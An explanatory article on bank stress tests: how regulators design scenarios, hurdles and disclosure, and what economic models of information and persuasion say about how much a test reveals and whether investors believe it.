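# Bank stress tests: how severe regulators make them, how much they reveal, and whether they are believed

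## What a bank stress test is and what makes one informative

A bank stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in an imagined recession and how much capital it would have left. Banks and other financial firms began running such tests on themselves in the 1990s, when better data and cheaper computing let risk managers quantify bad scenarios they had previously only described (Anderson 2016, *Stress Testing and Macroprudential Regulation*). Regulators adopted the method after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and their tests, called supervisory stress tests, are now routine. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (2026), tested 32 large banks against an imagined recession and estimated that they would lose nearly $708 billion and still stay above their required capital minimums. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority (EBA) coordinates the tests. It has picked 63 banks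 for the next one, which starts in January 2027, and plans to publish the results by the end of July (EBA 2026).

Investors believed the US stress test of 2009, but the European tests of 2010 and 2011 passed banks that soon needed rescue. The difference is partly due to how the tests were designed. The regulator chooses the hypothetical recession, the pass mark and what to publish, and those choices limit how much people outside the bank can learn.

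### Capital, loans and what outsiders cannot see

A bank's assets are mainly the loans it has made, along with cash, bonds and other securities. It pays for them with deposits, money borrowed in the markets, and capital, which comes from its owners. Capital is what the bank owns minus what it owes, not a reserve of money in a vault.

A small bank might have assets of 100, with 20 in cash and government bonds, 60 in mortgages and 20 in business loans. It owes 95 to depositors and other lenders, so its capital is 5. If borrowers default and the loans lose 2 in value, the assets fall to 98 while the debts stay at 95, so capital drops to 3. The owners bear the whole loss. Depositors are safe until losses exceed 5, when the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

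Regulators measure this cushion against the riskiness of the assets. Suppose the rules count cash and government bonds at zero, mortgages at half their value and business loans in full. The small bank's risk-weighted assets are then 0 + 30 + 20 = 50, and its capital ratio is 5 divided by 50, or 10%. (Most headline figures in recent tests use a strict measure of capital called common equity tier 1, which is roughly the shareholders' own money.)

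All of this depends on the 100 being right, and the 100 is largely the bank's own figure. Assets a bank holds to trade, its trading book, are recorded at market prices, which anyone can check. Assets it means to keep, its banking book, mostly are not. Loans are recorded at cost, less an allowance for expected defaults. The International Monetary Fund's guide to running these tests, *Macrofinancial Stress Testing* (2012), notes that bonds a bank intends to hold to maturity usually stay at book value too, unless they show large and lasting losses. A loan to a local builder, for example, has no daily market price. Shareholders can see the bank's total business lending but not the builder's payment history or collateral, which the bank knows.

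In the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026), projected loss rates on commercial and industrial loans range from 3.4% at one bank to 48.5% at another in the same recession. Most of the projected losses are in the banking book. Loans carried at cost account for $625 billion, compared with $37 billion from trading positions and failed trading partners.

This kind of ignorance harms even sound banks. Suppose investors know that half of all banks have shares worth 10 and half have shares worth 4, but cannot tell which are which. They will offer 7. Banks whose shares are worth 10 will avoid selling new ones at that price, so most of the willing sellers will be banks whose shares are worth 4. Once investors realize this, they will offer only 4. This problem, called adverse selection, can prevent sound banks from raising new capital.

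Depositors have a simpler response, which is to withdraw their money. They can do so at any time, whereas mortgages take decades to pay off, so a large sudden withdrawal can leave even a solvent bank short of cash. Suppose the small bank's depositors ask for 50. Its cash and bonds cover 20, so it has to sell loans to raise the other 30. Buyers who cannot judge those loans might pay 85 cents on the dollar, in which case the bank must sell loans that it values at about 35.3. The loss of 5.3 is more than all its capital, so the withdrawal has made a solvent bank insolvent. Depositors who foresee this have a reason to withdraw first, and when many do, the result is a run.

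A regulator can help with both problems because it can demand data that investors never see and can compare banks with one another.

### The steps of a test

Regulators first choose which banks to include. The US sample grew from 22 in 2025 to 32 in 2026 because the less complex large banks generally take part only every other year (Federal Reserve, 2026). The draft rules in the EBA's *2027 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2026) require banks to have at least €30 billion in assets to be included and are meant to cover about three quarters of the banking sector. They also let supervisors exclude banks whose business is poorly suited to the method.

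The banks then supply their starting figures, and any errors in them carry through to the results. If the small bank has failed to write off 2 of bad loans, its true capital is 3, and a further loss of 2.5 would leave it with a ratio of 1%, although the published result would be 5%. Some regulators therefore begin with an asset quality review, which checks whether banks have valued their loans correctly.

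The next part of a stress test is the scenario, an imagined recession. In the Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by 30%, commercial property prices by 39% and share prices by 58%. The Fed's projections cover nine quarters, compared with three years in the European tests. No formula determines how severe the recession should be, and Anderson lists the lack of a settled standard among the method's well-known drawbacks.

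Statistical models estimate each bank's losses under the scenario. They also estimate its income, because a bank still collects interest and fees in a recession. Over the nine quarters of the 2026 test, the 32 banks' combined revenue slightly exceeds their losses, leaving a pre-tax profit of $1.2 billion. Their combined capital ratio still falls from 12.8% to 11.2% before recovering to 12.7%, because the losses come before the income that offsets them.

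For the small bank, suppose the models predict loan losses of 4 and income of 1.5. The net loss is 2.5. Capital falls from 5 to 2.5 and, if risk-weighted assets stay at 50, the ratio after stress is

(5 − 2.5) / 50 = 5%.

Whether the bank passes depends on the hurdle rate, the ratio it must still have after the losses. With a hurdle of 5%, it just passes. With a hurdle of 6%, the same bank in the same recession needs capital of 3, has 2.5, and fails with a capital shortfall of 0.5. According to the IMF, regulators often set the hurdle at the existing legal minimum, though they can set it higher, for instance at the level where markets would still lend to the bank cheaply. The US minimum for common equity is 4.5%. The European draft has no hurdle, so no bank can formally fail, and supervisors instead use the results in their regular review of each bank.

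The regulator must also decide what to publish and what to require of the banks. Its disclosure policy, the rule on what it publishes, can range from one figure for the whole system to pages of detail on every bank. The Federal Reserve and the EBA now publish results for each bank. A supervisor can also order a bank to raise capital, cut its dividend or shrink a risky business. In the United States, the Federal Reserve normally uses the results to set each bank's stress capital buffer, an extra requirement on top of the minimum, but it froze those buffers until 2027 while it revised its models. The 2026 results therefore did not change any bank's requirement that year.

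Public authorities control nearly every step of a stress test, but in Europe they divide the work. The European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, write the adverse scenario. The EBA writes the method and publishes the results, but it cannot make a weak bank fix its problems. Bank supervisors check the figures and decide what happens to weak banks. The Federal Reserve does all of these jobs itself. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed voted 6–1 to seek outside comment on its models and scenarios every year before using them, and to average results over two years.

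Control differs most at the modelling step. In the Federal Reserve's top-down approach, the regulator runs its own models on data from the banks. In the European test, which is bottom-up, the banks run their own models. These can capture hedges and complicated securities that a regulator's model would miss, but the results also reflect each bank's assumptions, so it is hard to tell whether one bank did better than another because it was stronger or because its modellers were more optimistic. Banks also have an obvious motive to choose lenient assumptions, which is presumably why the EBA constrains them so tightly with caps, floors and prescribed formulas. A single official model treats all banks alike, but it may be wrong about all of them in the same way. An IMF survey of central banks and supervisors found that many authorities run both kinds of test and use their own model to check the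 banks' results.

### When a result should change someone's mind

Informativeness is the extent to which published results can change what a rational observer believes about each bank. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Suppose banks are either sound or weak. Then

P(sound | pass) = P(pass | sound) × P(sound) / P(pass),

where the upright bar means "given that", and P(pass) is the overall chance of a pass, counting sound and weak banks together.

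Suppose an investor is 80% confident that a bank is sound, and that sound banks pass the test 90% of the time and weak ones 30% of the time. The overall chance of a pass is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78, so after a pass the investor's confidence should rise to 0.72 / 0.78, about 92%. After a fail it should drop to 0.08 / 0.22, about 36%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these two figures average 80%, the confidence the investor started with. The same is true of any test, so a regulator cannot design one that, on average, makes a rational audience more optimistic.

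Now suppose every bank passes, sound or weak. P(pass | sound) and P(pass | weak) are both 1, so the overall chance of a pass is 1, and the investor who began at 80% stays at 80%. The same happens if every bank fails, so a very low hurdle and an impossibly high one are equally useless for telling banks apart.

A test is useless if every bank was certain to pass it, but if weak banks stood a real chance of failing and none did, the result is good news about all of them. The investor also has to estimate the chances of passing, here 90% for a strong bank and 30% for a weak one. An investor who suspects that the regulator lets weak banks pass will use 90% for both and learn nothing from a pass, even if the regulator was honest.

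To compare one test with another, economists use an ordering due to the statistician David Blackwell. Test A is at least as informative as test B if someone who had only A's results could reproduce B's by adding noise. In symbols, let A(a | t) be the chance that a bank of type t gets result a on test A, and B(b | t) the same for test B. The condition is that some set of probabilities N(b | a), which may depend on A's result but not on the bank's true type, satisfies

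B(b | t) = Σ N(b | a) × A(a | t), summing over a,

for every result b and every type t. Blackwell proved that this is equivalent to something more practical: anyone with a decision to make, whatever their aims and prior beliefs, can expect to do at least as well with A as with B.

Suppose a lenient regulator runs the test above but tosses a coin for each bank that fails, and announces a pass if the coin lands heads. The coin tosses add noise to the original results, so the announced results are less informative. The table shows the effect, again for an investor who starts at 80%.

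| Test | Sound banks that pass | Weak banks that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 92% | 36% |
| Original, with half the fails turned into passes | 95% | 65% | 85% | 36% |
| Lenient | 100% | 50% | 89% | 0% |
| Strict | 50% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| Everyone passes | 100% | 100% | 80% | never happens |

A fail is as damning under the coin-tossing regulator as it was before, only rarer. It is the pass that has lost value.

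Blackwell's ordering also ranks a published capital ratio above a bare pass/fail verdict, because anyone who has the ratio and the hurdle can work out the verdict, but nobody can work out the ratio from the verdict and the hurdle. In the 2026 US test, all 32 banks cleared the minimum, so the verdicts don't distinguish between them, yet their lowest ratios under stress ranged from 6.7% to 32.2%. The banks' accounts already showed some of that spread, but by no means all of it. First Citizens, State Street and Bank of New York Mellon entered the test with similar ratios, between 11.2% and 11.9%. In the Federal Reserve's projections, First Citizens' ratio fell to 6.7% and State Street's to 10.8%, while Bank of New York Mellon's hardly changed.

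Many pairs of tests, including the lenient and strict tests in the table, cannot be ranked by how informative they are. A fail on the lenient test proves that a bank is weak. Adding noise to the strict test could not reproduce that proof, because half the sound banks fail the strict test along with all the weak ones. But a pass on the strict test proves that a bank is sound, which no result on the lenient test can do. A depositor who only wants to avoid the worst banks may prefer the lenient test, while an investor who will buy only when certain that a bank is sound needs the strict one. Making a test harder can therefore change what people learn from it without making it more informative in Blackwell's sense.

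## Reassurance and discovery as aims of a test

A regulator may run a stress test to discover unknown weaknesses in banks, to reassure the investors and depositors whose money keeps banks open, or both. A test meant only for discovery could stay secret, because supervisors can order a weak bank to raise capital without telling the public why. But if the aim is to reassure investors and depositors, a test can reassure them only if they hear the results and believe them.

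### What officials want from a test

The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a stress test in 2026 that was aimed almost purely at discovery. An ordinary stress test starts from a recession and works out the losses, whereas a reverse stress test starts from a loss and works back to possible causes. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) covers 110 banks. Each had to devise a plausible geopolitical crisis that would cut its capital ratio by three percentage points, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB finds banks can model geopolitical shocks but gaps remain* (2026). Because the fall was the same for every bank, the results could not show investors which banks were stronger. But supervisors did learn about the banks' own stress-testing methods, in which ECB (2026) reported some weaknesses.

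American officials put more weight on reassurance in 2009, when they tested the 19 largest bank holding companies in the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). The day before the results came out, Geithner, Bernanke and colleagues (2009) said in *The Treasury Capital Assistance Program and the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that the extra capital would give markets, and the banks themselves, confidence that the banks could keep lending. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later said in *Stress Testing Banks* (2013) that publishing each bank's losses was "intended to restore public confidence". In the same speech, he also listed benefits that belong to discovery. Comparing banks shows supervisors which ones are outliers and need a closer look, and a common scenario shows how one shock would affect the whole system.

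European officials also had both aims. On 23 July 2010, CEBS (2010), the committee of supervisors that ran that year's EU test, said the test's purpose was to provide policy information about the banks' resilience. In a joint statement the same day, ECB (2010) called the results "an important step forward in restoring market confidence". According to the ECB's *Aggregate Report on the Comprehensive Assessment* (2014), a later exercise aimed to repair the problems it found, improve the information available about banks, and build confidence. It found 25 banks short of capital by a total of €25 billion. It offered assurance only that banks would be soundly capitalised once they had made the repairs.

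Discovering a problem can also reassure investors when supervisors can get it fixed, as the ECB intended, because investors have less to fear from a capital shortfall that is about to be filled. Discovery can also reassure investors who fear something worse than the truth. Bernanke (2010), in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program*, recalled that in early 2009 investors expected steep losses and were exceptionally unsure how steep they would be. Even a high loss estimate could help by ruling out higher ones.

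But publishing results can also make discovery harder. Supervisors have traditionally kept their findings confidential, partly so that bankers will speak frankly to examiners. *Disclosure of Stress Test Results* (Berlin, 2015) models how lenient a supervisor must be to get that frankness. In the model, a weak bank admits its weakness only if confessing gives it at least as good a chance as lying of avoiding a demand for more capital. Suppose the supervisor's own checks catch 70% of lies, and it never asks apparently sound banks for more capital. A lying bank then escapes 30% of the time, so the supervisor must also let off at least 30% of the banks that confess. Lenders know that some of the banks not asked for more capital are weak, so they charge more. The worse the supervisor's checks are, the more lenient it has to be, and the more likely Berlin finds publishing to be the better policy.

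### Persuading people who know the rule

A regulator that wants to reassure people may struggle to do so because they know its aim. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, show that it can sometimes succeed anyway. In their model, a sender and a receiver start with the same belief about some fact. The sender chooses a test. The receiver sees both the test and its result, revises the belief by Bayes' rule, and acts. The sender cannot lie about the result, but can choose a test that suits its purposes.

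The main example in "Bayesian Persuasion" is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the guilty 30% after a perfect one. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty.

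The same reasoning applies to banks. Suppose 40 of 100 banks are sound and 60 are weak, and investors lend to a bank only if they think it is at least 80% likely to be sound. The regulator can tell sound banks from weak ones and wants investors to fund as many banks as possible.

| Rule | Banks that pass | Belief that a passing bank is sound | Banks that investors fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | none | no result; belief stays at 40% | 0 |
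| Pass only sound banks | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Pass sound banks and one weak bank in six | 50 | 80% | 50 |
| Pass sound banks and half the weak ones | 70 | 57% | 0 |

Under the fully revealing rule, investors are certain that every bank they fund is sound, although 80% confidence would have been enough. The lenient rule therefore passes ten weak banks as well, and investors still fund every bank that passes. The regulator loses nothing by failing the rest, because investors would not have funded those banks at 40% confidence either. But if the regulator passes 30 weak banks instead of ten, a pass no longer persuades investors, and even the sound banks go without funds.

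Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to draw a graph with the investors' belief on the horizontal axis and the share of banks they fund on the vertical. The share is zero below a belief of 80% and one from there up. Any test splits the starting belief into new ones that average back to it, so the regulator can reach any height on a straight line between two points of the graph. The best line here runs from a belief of 0%, with no funding, to a belief of 80%, with full funding. At the starting belief of 40%, it is halfway up, which gives the 50% in the table. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of beliefs with the right average, some test produces it, so a regulator who is free to choose the test can always reach the highest line.

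The lenient rule, though, leaves investors no better or worse off than no test at all. An investor who earns 1 by lending to a sound bank and loses 4 by lending to a weak one breaks even when they believe the bank is exactly 80% likely to be sound. Under the fully revealing rule, investors fund 40 sound banks and gain 40. Under the lenient rule, they also fund ten weak banks and lose 4 on each, which cancels the gain.

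### How far a pass can raise confidence

The example follows from a general limit. Let p be the share of banks that investors believe to be sound before the test, and r the share they expect to pass. Bayes' rule multiplies P(pass | sound), which cannot be more than 1, by p / r, so

P(sound | pass) ≤ p / r.

Belief in a passing bank cannot exceed the starting belief divided by the pass rate. With p at 40%, a pass rate of 50% allows a belief of at most 80%, and a pass rate of 90% at most 44%. If investors need a belief of t before they lend, the regulator can pass at most a share p / t of the banks and still persuade them. The prosecutor's 60% is the same sum, 0.3 divided by 0.5. (Where p is larger than r, the only limit is 100%.)

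This limit holds whether or not the test is accurate, so investors can use it without knowing how the regulator's models work. In the ECB's 2014 exercise, 105 of the 130 banks had no shortfall, a pass rate of 81%. An investor who believed beforehand that 70% of the banks were sound, and who expected that pass rate, could be at most 87% confident that a bank that passed was sound. The published ratios could raise the investor's confidence in some of the passing banks, but only by lowering it in others.

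There are two ways around the limit. Repairs can increase p, because a weak bank that raises enough capital becomes sound. An unexpectedly high pass rate can also increase p if investors were unsure how weak the banking system was and believed the test was demanding.

Without one of these, a regulator must find many of the weak banks to reassure investors. Under the best rule in the example, the regulator fails 50 banks, all of them weak, so even one that cared only about calming investors would have to find 50 of the 60 weak banks. If it chose the 50 passes at random, only 20 of those banks would be sound, and investors would still put the chance that a passing bank is sound at 40%.

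This is true only when investors begin by refusing to lend. Suppose instead that investors know 90 banks in 100 are sound, but not which ones. They already fund all 100, and a fully revealing test would cut that to 90. Reassurance and discovery then conflict, and a regulator that wants only to keep banks funded does best to disclose nothing.

### The assumptions behind the result

The model's result depends first on investors knowing the rule and sharing the regulator's starting belief about how many banks are sound. The best rule leaves investors only just willing to lend, so it has no room for error. If they think 39% of banks are sound, not 40%, they will put the chance that a passing bank is sound at 79%, which is too low for them to fund any. A cautious regulator would pass fewer weak banks than the model's best rule does. If it passed one in ten of them, 46 banks would be funded instead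 of 50, but investors would still lend even if they thought only 30% of banks were sound.

A regulator might try to deceive investors about the rule, for instance by saying it passes one weak bank in six and then passing half. The number of passes would tend to expose this, since investors would expect about 50 and see 70. But they would need detailed results to tell whether the banks were better than they had thought or the test was more lenient than announced. Bernanke credited the SCAP's success partly to publishing enough detail for outside analysts to assess the findings.

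The regulator must also keep to its rule after seeing the results, which is hardest in a crisis. Suppose it has promised to pass only 10 of the 60 weak banks, and investors will fund any bank that passes. It could then rescue an eleventh weak bank just by passing it, and then a twelfth. Investors who expect this will distrust every pass. Kamenica and Gentzkow avoid this problem by assuming that the sender of the information, here the regulator, cannot distort or conceal a result. They defend the assumption with cases where law or procedure binds the sender. American prosecutors, for example, must disclose material evidence that favours the defendant, and drug companies must submit the design of a trial before running it. Where nothing binds the sender, the model still gives an upper limit on what persuasion can achieve.

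Many public bodies fall somewhere in between. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank that sometimes issues its official report and sometimes whatever message a political leader prefers. In the bank example, suppose the official rule is to fail every weak bank, but political pressure turns some fails into passes. If that happens to one weak bank in six, investors still fund 50 banks. If it happens to one in five, 12 weak banks pass, investors' belief that a passing bank is strong drops to 77%, and they fund none. A regulator that expects such pressure therefore has no room to pass weak banks by choice.

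The regulator may not want what society wants. The model works equally well for a prosecutor who cares only about winning. Each weak bank that passes costs investors 4, a loss that may be justified if the bank's collapse would cost everyone else more, but not if passing it only saves the regulator from embarrassment. The model gives the same best rule in both cases.

A regulator may pass some weak banks in good faith. Goldstein and Leitner (2013), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, study a regulator whose only aim is to minimise expected losses in the banking system. When banks on average have too little capital, this regulator gives a high score to all the sound banks and adds weak ones until the group's average capital falls to the level that banks need. It does not always choose the strongest of the weak banks, because a weaker one lowers the average more but may also gain more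 from a high score.

Closer interests between the regulator and investors do not always make a test more informative either. Suppose investors become keener to lend and will fund any bank they think is at least 60% likely to be sound. The regulator can then pass 66 banks in 100, including 26 weak ones, and all of them will be funded. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer agreement can make a test more or less informative, because it gives the sender more reason to inform the receiver but also means that less information is enough to persuade.

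### A regulator's own reputation

Regulators also have to consider what a test will lead people to believe about the regulator. In *Information Management in Banking Crises*, Shapiro and Skeie (2013) model a regulator that knows how hard it would be to find money for a failing bank, while everyone else has to guess. Depositors may run if they think the regulator won't provide the money, and banks may gamble if they think it will. The regulator would like depositors to believe it can find money easily and banks to believe it can't, but both groups see the same actions.

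Even doing nothing sends a message. In the simplest version of the model, a regulator with easy access to money rescues a weak bank, and one without it leaves the bank alone and hopes. Let α be the share of banks that are sound and z the chance that the regulator is short of money. A bank that the regulator leaves alone is then sound with probability

α / (α + z(1 − α)).

If 60% of banks are sound and the regulator has a 50% chance of being short of money, a bank that the regulator leaves alone has a 75% chance of being sound. If the regulator has a 90% chance of being short, that figure falls to 62.5%. A reputation for having money therefore makes inaction more reassuring, and a regulator that is secretly short of money can use that reputation to hide a weak bank.

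When banks can respond by gambling, a regulator may act against its immediate preference. One with plenty of money may refuse to rescue a weak bank in order to look tough, while one with little may rescue a weak bank in order to look well funded. Shapiro and Skeie interpret Ireland's guarantee of a banking sector too large for it to support as an example of the latter, though they admit that the effect of reputation is hard to isolate in real cases. Shapiro and Zeng find that a regulator faces a similar conflict over the tests themselves, which it may make soft to encourage lending or tough to discourage risk-taking.

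A supervisor may also worry about looking incompetent. In a model by Alan Morrison and Lucy White, as Shapiro and Skeie describe it, supervisors keep bad banks open because closing one would make depositors at other banks doubt the supervisors' ability to spot bad banks. A supervisor might keep a bad bank open to prevent a panic, or only to hide a mistake.

Shapiro and Skeie then let the regulator decide, before it knows the condition of any bank, whether to run a test that reveals everything. If depositors are pessimistic, the regulator gains by testing, because otherwise it has to put money into sound banks just to show that they are sound. A regulator short of money would rather hide weak banks while depositors are optimistic, so it runs the test only after depositors have lost confidence.

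## How severe a test should be

A regulator makes several choices that affect how severe a stress test is and how many banks fail it. The imagined recession is only one of them, though news reports tend to focus on it.

### How a frightening scenario can make an easy test

A test's severity depends on how deep the recession is, which risks the test covers, how large a loss the models estimate for each shock, what counts as capital, how high the hurdle is, and whether banks may change their balance sheets during the scenario. A regulator can assume a deep recession and still run an easy test by being lenient on the other factors.

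The small bank described earlier, with capital of 5 and risk-weighted assets of 50, ended its recession with a ratio of 5%, which fails a 6% hurdle. Suppose the regulator imagines a much deeper recession, in which the bank would lose 6 on its loans and 1 on its government bonds. With income still at 1.5, the bank would be insolvent. The table starts from that result and adds one lenient choice in each row.

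| Choice, added to those above it | Capital left | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every loss | −0.5 | 50 | −1% |
| Leave out the losses on government bonds | 0.5 | 50 | 1% |
| Predict loan losses of 5 instead of 6 | 1.5 | 50 | 3% |
| Count 1 of long-term debt as capital | 2.5 | 50 | 5% |
| Let the bank sell 10 of business loans at full value | 2.5 | 40 | 6.25% |

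The bank failed in the mild recession and now passes in one that would bankrupt it, although the regulator has not changed the hurdle. Something like the case in the second row happened in Europe in 2010. The ECB's technical note, which ForexLive (2010) reprinted, described the adverse assumptions as "a substantial stress" but applied losses only to government bonds held in the trading book.

Regulators can rule out the last row by assuming that balance sheets stay the same throughout the test. The National Bank of Ukraine's *Stress Test Results 2019* lists this assumption among the reasons to read its findings with caution, since some banks were growing. The assumption can also make a test too easy, because it leaves out what happens if all banks sell loans at once. Prices fall and credit becomes scarce, which deepens the recession. In *Designing Effective Macroprudential Stress Tests*,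 Demekas (2015) argues that a test of the whole banking system should include such reactions.

The EU's 2025 test shows that a scenario alone reveals little about how severe a test is. In the scenario, the EU's output fell by 6.3% over three years, and the journalists Za and Koranyi reported that banks would lose €547 billion, compared with €496 billion in the 2023 test. Yet all the banks met their core capital requirements. According to the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results*, their combined capital ratio stayed above 11%, higher than in previous tests. This could mean that the test was easier or that the banks were stronger. To find out, an outsider would have to examine the assumptions about income and losses as well as the recession.

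Even the severity of the recession is hard to measure. In *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress tests*, ECB economists Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025) measure it separately from the banks' losses, partly because some shocks that hurt the economy help banks. Rising interest rates, for instance, can widen the gap between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays on deposits. One of their measures runs from 0.5, for a scenario that needs no unusual shocks, to 1, for one that needs extremely unlikely shocks. The 2023 scenario scores about 0.93 and the 2025 scenario 0.90. But the 2025 scenario is the harsher of the two when they compare economic output in each scenario with the output that its level of financial stress would normally bring. Dallari and Gattini (2026) use a similar method and find that most EBA scenarios of the past decade were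 worse than a one-in-ten outcome. The 2023 scenario, the harshest on the first measure, is one of their two exceptions.

Regulators can also make a test harder to pass by raising the hurdle instead of making the scenario harsher. To pass, a bank needs a starting ratio of at least the hurdle plus the fall in its ratio during the scenario. A bank whose ratio falls five percentage points therefore needs 10% to clear a 5% hurdle, the same as a bank whose ratio falls seven points and faces a 3% hurdle. Parlatore and Philippon (2019), in a draft of *Designing Stress Scenarios*, make this point with hurdles of 9% and 7%. But the two methods are interchangeable only for a single bank. A higher hurdle raises the required starting ratio by the same amount for every bank, whereas a steeper fall in house prices mainly hurts mortgage lenders and so can help the regulator identify them.

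### Learning from the losses banks report

In the published version of that paper, Parlatore and Philippon (2025) study a regulator that does not know how exposed each bank is to risks such as falling house prices. The regulator chooses a scenario, asks the banks how much they would lose in it, and uses the answers to estimate their exposures. It can then order changes at the banks that worry it.

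The regulator revises its estimates with a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining an earlier estimate with a noisy measurement. It works out what loss it expected a bank to report, compares that with the loss the bank did report, and adjusts its estimate in proportion to the surprise. For one bank and one risk, the update is

new estimate = m + K × (y − s × m), with K = s × V / (s² × V + E).

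Here m is the earlier estimate of the bank's exposure, and V is the variance of that estimate, which measures how unsure the regulator is. The size of the shock is s, the reported loss is y, and E is the variance of the bank's error in predicting its losses. The regulator reacts more to a surprise when it was unsure beforehand and less when the bank's reported loss is unreliable.

Suppose the regulator thinks a bank loses 1 for every 10% fall in house prices, give or take 0.5, so V is 0.25. It asks about a 30% fall, so s is 3 and it expects a loss of 3. The bank reports a loss of 5. If E is 0.75, then K is 0.25 and the new estimate is 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. Taking the report at face value would have given 1.67. The regulator's margin of uncertainty shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25.

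A larger shock makes banks' exposures easier to see. If house prices barely fall, a heavily exposed bank and a lightly exposed one report nearly the same loss, and modelling errors hide the difference. But banks build their models on past data, which contain few crashes of 60%, so the models' errors grow with the shock. In the 2019 draft, Parlatore and Philippon assume that the error variance eventually grows faster than the square of the shock. Under that assumption, the regulator learns less from a harsher scenario once the shock passes a certain size. For example, the error variance could be 0.25 × (1 + s³ / 13.5), which has the form they use, where s is the fall in house prices in tens of percentage points. A 10% fall then reduces the regulator's uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, from 0.5 to 0.36. A 30% fall reduces it to 0.25, but a 60% fall reduces it only to 0.28.

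The ECB found similar errors in the 2026 reverse stress test, where some banks were inconsistent in translating shocks into effects on capital and liquidity. Parlatore and Philippon also assume that banks answer as well as they can. A bank that deliberately skews its answers adds a further error, which the regulator can correct for only if it knows roughly how large the error is.

When banks face several risks, the regulator also has to choose which to stress. A bigger fall in share prices in the scenario makes the reported loss a better guide to a bank's share holdings and a worse guide to its mortgages, unless banks with large exposures to shares also tend to have large exposures to mortgages. Risks that many banks share deserve more weight, because each bank's reported loss helps the regulator estimate the other banks' exposures.

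The best scenario also depends on what the regulator can do with the results. If it could cut every exposure at little cost, it could do so without a test. When cuts disrupt useful lending, it gains more from knowing which banks need them. In the draft's numerical examples, as one exposure becomes more costly to reduce, the regulator stresses that risk more, until it stresses nothing else. It handles the other risk by ordering larger cuts without knowing which banks need them. In a later presentation, Parlatore and Philippon (2020) report that the regulator does not always stress a risk more when the exposure is more costly to reduce. This is probably because the regulator would order few cuts if they were very costly, so it would gain little from knowing which banks need them.

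The regulator may also respond with a general capital requirement. Parlatore and Philippon (2022) find that the best requirement covers a bank's losses in an adverse scenario, while targeted cuts depend on how the regulator's remaining uncertainty relates to the risks. A scenario has to be plausible if it sets capital, but not if it is meant only for learning. The United States normally uses one scenario for both purposes. According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a bank's stress capital buffer is the fall in its capital ratio under the scenario plus four quarters of planned dividends. A harsher scenario can therefore raise capital requirements even if the regulator learns nothing from it.

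### Why a test might fail sound banks

A regulator also harms a bank by announcing that it failed the test. Lenders may charge the bank more, and it may have to sell new shares on poor terms. The regulator can reduce this stigma of failure by making the test harder.

Orlov, Zryumov and Skrzypacz (2023) find in *The Design of Macroprudential Stress Tests* that the best single test has a scenario harsh enough to fail all the weak banks and some sound ones. Suppose 20 of 100 banks are weak. If only those 20 fail, investors know that every failed bank is weak. If 20 sound banks also fail, a failed bank is only 50% likely to be weak, but investors can still be certain that the 60 banks that pass are sound.

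The harsher test spreads the same bad news over twice as many banks. That helps if a bank's distress grows faster than investors' doubts about it, because two banks under mild suspicion then suffer less in total than one known to be weak. In *Market Information in Banking Supervision*, Ding, Guembel and Ozanne (2024) trace the result to this feature of the model, which economists call a convex cost of distress.

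In an example with invented numbers, the cost of distress for a bank that fails the test is 10 times the square of the probability that it is weak. That cost is 10 when the probability is 100%, 2.5 when it is 50% and 0.4 when it is 20%. Each bank that fails must also raise capital, at a cost of 2.

| Banks that fail | Chance that a failed bank is weak | Total cost of distress | Total cost of raising capital | Sum |
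|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 weak | 100% | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| 20 weak and 20 sound | 50% | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| All 100 | 20% | 40 | 200 | 240 |

Failing every bank would remove most of the stigma, but 80 sound banks would have to raise capital they don't need. Failing only 20 of the sound banks along with the weak ones is a compromise, though each of those 20 bears a cost of 4.5 to make the weak banks harder to identify.

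Orlov and colleagues find that a regulator can do better by first strengthening banks as a precaution and then running a test that fails only the weak ones. If every bank has to take capital in the first step, taking it carries no stigma. The extra capital also makes failing the later test less dangerous. Suppose it reduces the cost of distress for a bank known to be weak from 10 to 2. Failing only the 20 weak banks then costs 80, made up of 40 in distress and 40 in new capital. That is 100 less than the best row in the table, so the two steps are worthwhile if the first costs less than 100. Orlov and colleagues compare this sequence to the US government's capital injections of 2008, which came before the SCAP of 2009. They also relate their results to the Federal Reserve's decision to test banks twice in 2020, during the pandemic.

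In the Bayesian persuasion example, the regulator deliberately made the opposite mistake and passed some weak banks along with all the sound ones. Ding and colleagues note that models of bank runs generally lead to such tests.

The two results differ because confidence affects banks differently in the two models. In the model of runs, lenders either fund a bank or don't. They won't fund a failed bank whether they think it 50% or 100% likely to be weak, so the regulator gains nothing by making a fail less damning and can help weak banks only by passing them. Under convex distress costs, there is no such cut-off, and each further loss of confidence hurts more than the last. The regulator therefore needs to make a fail less damning, which requires failing some sound banks too. So a regulator facing a run has reason to be lenient, and one worried about the damage a fail does to banks has reason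 to be harsh. In a real crisis, a regulator may well face both problems.

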